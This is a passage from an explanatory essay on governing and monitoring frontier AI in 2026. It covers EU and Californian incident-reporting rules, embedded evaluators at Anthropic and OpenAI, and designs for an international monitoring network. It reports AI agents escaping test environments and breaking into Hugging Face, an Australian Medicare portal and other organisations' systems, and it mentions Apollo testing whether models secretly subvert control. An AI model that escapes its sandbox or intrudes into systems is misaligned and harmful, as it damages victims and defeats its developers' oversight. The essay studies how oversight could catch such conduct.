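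Signatories must also report serious incidents. According to the law firm BCLP, they have two days if they know or reasonably suspect that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The longest deadline is 15 days. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases.

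The Act's main gap is that it covers only models on the EU market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company could therefore use its best model internally for months without sending anyone a Model Report.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes closer to covering internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and control catastrophic risks, including in internal deployment. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries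 are the closest these laws come to regular monitoring of unreleased models, but the companies do the assessments themselves.

| Rule | What the company reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Two weeks |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | AI Office | 2 to 15 days after learning of them |
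| California, SB 53 | Risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | About every three months |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incidents | State government | 72 hours |

California counts loss of control over a model as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, so an agent's break-in to another company's computers would probably not qualify if nobody was hurt.

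SB 53 fines a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. How much this achieves depends on what the frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". A breach of such a promise would be hard to prove in court, and the fines give companies a reason to keep their wording vague. Some have revised their frameworks since the study.

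The United States has a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies signed on 29 September 2026. They pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. Companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

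The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August, and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### The Commission's first questions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. They included questions about how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release.

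The Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October about agents that had escaped from test environments. On 6 November it sent both more detailed questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

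Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, explained the second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had no overall picture, partly because the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

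Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, since they happened during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission believes this happened with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that the official's broad reading will cause the first legal fights over the law. If the official is right, the Commission learns about an unreleased model only after it has caused trouble outside the company.

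Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that in early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information.

### Two incidents as tests of reporting speed

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

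The Hugging Face incident became public much faster. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates its start to 9 July, when an agent got out of an OpenAI test environment. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack itself to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
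| Event | 18 June | 9 July |
| OpenAI learns that its agents were responsible | August | 20 July |
| Delay before OpenAI knew | 44 to 74 days | 11 days |
| Delay before OpenAI told others | 10 to 40 days | At most 11 days |

The ranges arise because some dates are known only to the month. In the Medicare case, at least half of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. Legal deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so they could have shortened only the rest of the delay. If Europe's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 5 September at the latest, even if it had found out on the last day of August.

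OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face intrusion sooner, most likely because the victim was capable. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, made it public and reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which many organisations could not do. Relying on victims is also a weak basis for a monitoring system, because it detects only agents that attack someone else, and only after the attack, whereas the IMS needs no victim to detect a nuclear test.

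Anthropic's experience suggests that companies could find some incidents earlier by reviewing their own records. Apparently prompted by the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its past test runs and found three in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. It announced them on 30 July, although the earliest dated back to April.

Searching such records continuously would produce false alarms, as seismic monitoring does. Three incidents in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000. Suppose that an automatic check catches all three and wrongly flags one ordinary run in a thousand. Then

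share of flagged runs that are real = 3 ÷ (3 + 140,000 × 0.001) ≈ 2 percent

A few people could read 143 flagged runs in about a week, so the check is worth having. Doing the same for the everyday work a company gives its agents would be much harder, because there is far more of it.

### How much of the research AI is doing

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that the model does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. No other published figure bears so directly on how fast the next models might arrive, but nobody outside the company can recalculate it because the records of who did what are private. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, as it acknowledged when it published the index in September, so a newer model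 with different standards could change the figure even if the work stayed the same.

Two readings also say little about the future. Taking 1 percent as the February figure, a forecast for February 2027 depends almost entirely on the curve:

| Assumption | Share in February 2027 |
|---|---|
| The share rises by the same number of points every six months | 51 percent |
| The share follows an S-curve (the odds grow by the same factor) | 92 percent |
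| The share itself grows by the same factor | Over 100 percent, which is impossible |

The index also does not measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26 percent of a fixed amount of work instantly, the whole would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speed-up would have to come mostly from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

From August to late October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine the speed of its research from the inside. METR had access to data on training and computing, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto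 freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. On a benchmark index the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from the use of AI. If this means 80 percent of the 0.9 increase over the earlier pace, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help.

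The inside data raised METR's estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post on the reactions, that someone who looked only at public models could have made a case that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

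In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had raised a similar objection to an earlier risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

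The November assessment also has weaknesses. Real research may have sped up less than the benchmark scores suggest, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders face a more serious limitation, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages and said the public must now rely on its judgment "more than we consider ideal".

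On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed what Anthropic told the public in August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

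Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had reasons to convince investors that it was moving fast and regulators that it was safe. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report on where the company stood under its own policy. Until that report is published, outsiders have the company's judgment about its own threshold and the doubts of a well-informed reviewer, but they cannot see most of the evidence.

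### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress and committed his company to embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

The case for placing evaluators inside AI companies is that risks arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, which an evaluator who receives only the model cannot check.

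For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited reasoning and private information on how staff used and monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of tied to product launches, which is closer to how a standing network works. But METR needed the companies' approval to publish any of their private information.

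Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had also started work. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk team. Employees may tell them anything except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

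Anthropic ranks its evaluators in three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The others are Transluce and Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

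| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about models subverting control |
| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
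| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention employee-level access. The criticism seems fair, because Apollo gets selected models, selected data and a fixed set of questions, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic can investigate things that nobody planned to show them. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still widen access.

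Neither arrangement has run long enough to judge. METR's November reports on Anthropic came from the separate assessment that began in August, which let the company redact any non-public information. The first reports under the October terms will show whether the "narrow" categories are narrow in practice.

### Secrecy, independence, cost and penalties

Companies have real secrets to protect. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that a detailed account of what was speeding up Anthropic's research would also speed up competitors, which would make the risk worse. That is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a government could read it privately. The AI Act already lets the Commission ask for technical documentation. A government that received the evidence would have to keep it secret, which the Americans and British failed to do with debris detection after 1949.

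Independence is harder to secure. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no payment, but it depends on the companies for access and computing. It criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports within six months, so this dependence does not seem to have softened its findings so far. The larger worry is that a company may not invite an evaluator back, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement.

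Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, doubts that the teams are large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but Krell points out that those banks get teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Money could fix the problem of scale. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, six people at each of four companies would cost just under $10 million a year, and thirty at each would cost $48 million. Finding 120 people who understand frontier models and do not already work for a developer would probably be harder than funding them.

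For a company with $40 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission has never fined an AI developer under its rules, and doing so could worsen its relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Uuk reports that an open letter from European civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asks the Commission to use its full powers, including fines and removing models from the market. The letter also says that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Without that capacity, a large fine would deter late reporting more than inaccurate reporting.

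Employees could expose a false report. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, and California protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities. Large developers there must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Under OpenAI's more cautious agreement with Apollo, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but asking for confirmation could reveal who had talked, particularly in a small team.

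A whistleblower can report only what somebody inside has noticed. In the Medicare case OpenAI itself did not know for at least six weeks.

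## Proposals for a purpose-built AI monitoring network

Nobody planned the testing programmes, reporting duties and embedded evaluators of 2026 as one network, but several researchers have published designs for one. The designs differ mainly in how much access the monitors would have, from what any paying customer can see to what permanent inspectors could see inside companies and data centres.

| Design | What it would measure | Who would run it | Whose consent it needs | What exists in late 2026 |
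|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government as customer | AI products, published research, computing power | A government, with contractors | Nobody's | Government testing institutes; private trackers of computing power |
| Developers' own indicators | AI's share of AI research | Developers, reporting to regulators or evaluators | The developers' | Anthropic's index; no shared format |
| Tracking at home and abroad | Capabilities, incidents, chip stocks | National governments | Lawmakers' at home, other governments' abroad | Reporting laws in a few places; METR's team at Anthropic |
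| International agency | National regulators and large training runs | An agency of member states | Governments' | A network of national testing institutes |
| Chip verification | What the chips are doing | Inspectors from treaty members | Chip makers', data-centre owners' and governments' | Prototypes |

### Monitoring as a customer

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have, repeating the measurements often enough to notice changes. Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge and Clark worked at Anthropic. They started from a 2019 study in which the US standards agency tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. They wanted governments to collect such results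 continuously.

Governments would also track published research, benchmark scores and the computing power used to train new models. Computing power would give early warning because the abilities of language models depended closely on it, so a government that knew who was using the most would know who was likely to have the next powerful model. Officials would choose the questions, keep the data and pay outside researchers for specialised work.

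A footnote in the plan ruled out privileged access to corporate information, so officials would see only what an ordinary customer could see and would not need any company's consent.

Whittlestone and Clark argued that convening a panel of experts whenever a question came up was not an adequate substitute for monitoring, because officials often learn that they need a panel only if somebody is already watching the field.

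Governments have since built part of this. The British and American institutes test models, sometimes before release, which is more access than the plan called for. But two private organisations do the best-known work, Epoch AI on computing power and METR on the progress of models. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that without government investment, companies would fund measurement bodies that served commercial interests. METR is an exception, as it takes no payment from companies. Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that governments would fall further behind companies in what they knew. The European Commission learned of some agent escapes from the press, which suggests that this prediction was right.

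The rule against privileged access now looks like the plan's main weakness, because a customer never sees the models that companies use only internally.

### Indicators from inside the developers

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review of forecasts of very capable AI, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that decision-makers have no continuous, real-time information on what models can do. A yearly assessment would be too slow if very capable AI could arrive in the late 2020s. They propose a method closer to financial trading, in which analysts follow many imperfect signals at once and correct their statistical models as news comes in.

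They consider AI's contribution to AI research the signal most relevant to sudden progress. A developer could count the experiments that AI agents run and how long they last, the share of code changes and experiments that agents write, and how often they fail. It could also record which research problems its staff delegate to agents.

Only the developers have these records, so RAND proposes that they do the counting. They would use a common format from the start and could keep the results private at first. If governments later agreed to coordinate, developers could pass the totals to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company that reported a high figure on its own might attract regulators' attention and bad publicity, so Sarma and colleagues suggest joint commitments or an agreement arranged by government.

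Anthropic's index of the share of research that Claude "leads" is one company's version of this. Nobody can combine it with another developer's figures until both companies define the work the same way.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. If Anthropic's index kept rising linearly, it would pass 50 percent around February 2027, although work that Claude leads under supervision may not count as substantially automated. Sarma and colleagues also caution against treating indicators as trip wires. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and used up benchmarks that were meant to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. This caution is hard to combine with a 50 percent trigger, which is of little use unless someone has decided beforehand what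 to reconsider.

RAND discloses that three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, drafted most of the text under the direction of its researchers, who checked and revised it. RAND wants companies, including these three, to report on themselves.

### Tracking capabilities at home and abroad

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, considers a treaty that bans training above a set amount of compute. He lists 15 developments that could prevent such a treaty. Six would be difficult to reverse. Five others, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse.

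Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the leading open models are about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that has trained a dangerous model cannot prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy.

Barnett therefore wants governments to know about such models before developers finish or release them. He would require domestic developers to report capabilities, incidents and how many chips they hold, and would protect whistleblowers. Governments could also interview staff regularly and station inspectors permanently at the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

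He offers less on tracking progress abroad. The United States and China could tell each other where their large data centres are and how their internal models are performing, but either could leave things out. He points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might find it hard to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

Nobody knows in advance how capable a model will be, or how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett therefore expects no clear warning before it is too late to act, and concludes that governments should act early. But a monitoring network cannot report that a model has reached a dangerous level if nobody can recognise that level, and Barnett says that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. His argument is stronger for measures that do not depend on recognising it, such as recording where the chips are and which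 companies have a new model.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar agency that would certify national AI regulators. Only countries with a certified regulator could import advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to consent. The agency would also help its members share the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the network of national testing institutes that the United States, Britain, Japan and others had formed by 2024. It would later pilot inspections of data centres.

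Belfield draws on nuclear precedents because frontier training uses large, visible and expensive equipment that inspectors can count. He adds that the chip supply chain has fewer companies than the nuclear one. Each sensitive nuclear product under export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

He says openly that the proposal assumes more compute will keep producing better models. It would be much less attractive if developers needed far less compute or could spread training over many sites. The first has partly happened, as GPT-5 showed.

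*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also takes the IAEA as its model. The methods in the table come from that paper, and the pairing is approximate.

| What the IAEA does | Proposed equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Inspects declared sites | Physical audits of data centres |
| Watches them with cameras and motion detectors | Tamper-resistant reports from the chips |
| Keeps accounts of nuclear material | Tracking of critical components, identity checks on cloud customers |
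| Studies satellite images and public information | Satellite images and data on energy use |
| Samples the environment for traces of undeclared work | None |

Environmental sampling is the method most like the filter papers of 1949, because it can reveal secret work by the material that escapes.

The IAEA also compares plants with their design documents. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors could do the same at data centres to check for hidden rooms of undeclared chips. Cameras could then show whether anyone removed or altered the declared chips. Whistleblowers could still expose a violator that spread its training over many small sites that inspectors never found.

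### Reports from the chips

An inspector in a data centre cannot see what the chips are computing. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal by Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the owner's secrets stay safe.

Suppose that a treaty requires a site to leave 100,000 chips idle, and the owner secretly uses 19,500 of them, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days. The chance that 20 random puzzles miss every busy chip is

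0.805²⁰ ≈ 1 percent

If better methods reduce the chips needed to 2,200 two years later, an auditor using 20 puzzles would miss all of them 64 percent of the time, and would need 104 puzzles for a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. That is still few enough that random sampling works well even for fairly small violations.

The harder problem is that chips in real data centres answer users' questions all day, and a chip doing permitted work fails the test just as one in a secret training run does. A useful monitor has to tell training from ordinary use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests connecting the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so chips on slow cables could in effect only answer questions. The cables would have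 to be checked, and the rule would fail if someone found a way to train with less communication.

No government could rely on such tools yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a forum post by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and sending inspectors to check. The draft treaty also expects either this or continuous on-site monitoring until the technology matures. Shutting down would be effective, but customers would lose AI services they already use, which makes a treaty less likely.

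### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The basic argument from nuclear monitoring is that countries will not keep, or even sign, an agreement if they cannot check on each other. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control would fail without a way to check compliance, just as nuclear disarmament would.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains why AI may be harder to check than missiles. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell one type of missile from another, and experts on both sides could test such a measurement against an objective standard. The paper argues that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not yet produced evidence that the whole field would accept.

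Unlike a nuclear explosion, an improvement in an AI model releases no burst of energy. Advocates of an AI agency modeled on the IAEA can reply that the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium rather than waiting for explosions, and that an AI agency could do the same with chips. However, Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, and the plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall nearly that fast.

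Critics can also object that AI progress is continuous, so there may be no event to report. Continuity helps monitoring in one way, because a model keeps its abilities, whereas an explosion is over in an instant. An evaluator who misses a dangerous ability in one test may find it in the next. If each quarterly test had an independent 30 percent chance of finding it, the chance of finding it within a year would be 1 – 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. In practice the tests would not be independent, because a suite that lacks the right task will miss the ability every time. Somebody could also copy the model before a test finds the ability.

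Evaluators also have to keep changing what they look for. When researchers introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, close to the level of human experts, and the test could no longer separate the leading models. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to fund institutions that keep writing new tests. This is sensible, but it requires test writers to anticipate what models will do next, which people have not been good at. In an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and skilled forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve on a set of benchmarks.

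Private companies hold most of the evidence, but private companies also own many American nuclear power plants, and the law requires them to admit inspectors. A legislature could require the same of AI developers in its own country, but not of foreign ones. Dust from the first Soviet test drifted across the border, so AFOAT-1 could detect it without Soviet consent, but nothing equivalent leaves a foreign company's servers. An AI monitoring network would therefore resemble the IAEA, which works with governments' consent, much more than AFOAT-1.

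### When it pays to build early

Nobody knows when a dangerous capability will appear, so the case for starting now cannot rest on a date. Suppose that the network costs c a year, that the event has a chance p of happening in a given year, and that the network would notice it with a chance q. D is the loss that a timely warning would have prevented. Then

expected loss without the network = p × D

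expected loss with it, including its cost = c + p × (1 – q) × D

Waiting a year saves c but gives up p × q × D, so it pays to build now if

p × q × D > c

With invented inputs of c = $100 million, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the loss has to exceed $2 billion. The cost is plausible, since monthly tests of four developers, thirty evaluators at each developer and a body to monitor open sources would cost roughly $90 million a year.

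The next table varies q and keeps c and p the same. The first row uses the CTBTO's figure for a one-kiloton explosion, and the values in the other rows are invented.

| What the network can see | q | Loss needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Debris from an explosion in the air | 0.97 | $1.0 billion |
| All four leading developers from the inside, with a 60 percent chance of noticing | 0.6 | $1.7 billion |
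| One of the four from the inside, and the event is equally likely at each | 0.15 | $6.7 billion |
| Only buildings and power supplies | 0.02 | $50 billion |

The three factors are multiplied together, so none matters more than the others arithmetically. But someone who accepts that dangerous AI is likely and would do great harm can still reject a network if they think it would detect nothing. The network's builders can also do more about q than about the other two factors. For AI, q depends mostly on access, and persuading the other three developers to admit evaluators would quadruple it.

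If the loss D is large enough, almost any network looks worthwhile. For a loss of a trillion dollars, a q of 0.001 would be enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that such reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending on precaution, and they say they cannot measure how much innovation premature rules would prevent. The formula is more useful for comparing designs that cost the same and funding the one that adds most to q.

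D also shrinks if nobody acts on the warning. A government that has not decided how to respond to a dangerous model might gain little from learning of it early.

A network improves with practice, so operating it early has a benefit that the formula leaves out. Suppose a new network had only a 0.3 chance of noticing the event in its first year, but that year's experience raised the next year's chance by 0.2. The two gains add up to 0.5, so the loss again has to exceed about $2 billion, ignoring the one-in-ten chance the event happens before the second year. The American planners of 1947 wanted sampling flights to start at once for a similar reason.

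A network that takes two years to set up detects nothing during that time, so the relevant p is the chance of the event in the year when the network would start work. Sarma and colleagues accept that under the shortest forecasts most of their proposals would come too late, and they take this as a reason to begin immediately.

### Steps taken in late 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. If agents like OpenAI's escaped ones broke into Chinese infrastructure, for example, Washington could use the channel to assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

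Such a hotline only passes on what one of the governments already knows, so it does not raise q by itself. Its rules are also unclear. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements before the November meeting did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

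Another agenda item was more relevant to detection. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they used similar tests, each could better understand the other's results. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the two governments also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

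An international agency looks further away. On the same visit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Technical research has continued. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the summit, examines what the two countries could learn from earlier cooperation on verification.

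Other governments want more, and in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. They want the registry to become public eventually, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

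A French-led declaration in November came closest to the language of a monitoring network. It promised "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The signatories, which included Canada, Japan, Norway, Anthropic and OpenAI, also planned a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format so that readers could compare models. The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to the text but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

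The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for a global dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

On 3 December American officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. According to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to publish a timetable for technical controls that would stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Controls like these could help a company learn sooner what its own agents have done, since the main delay in the Medicare case was in finding this out.
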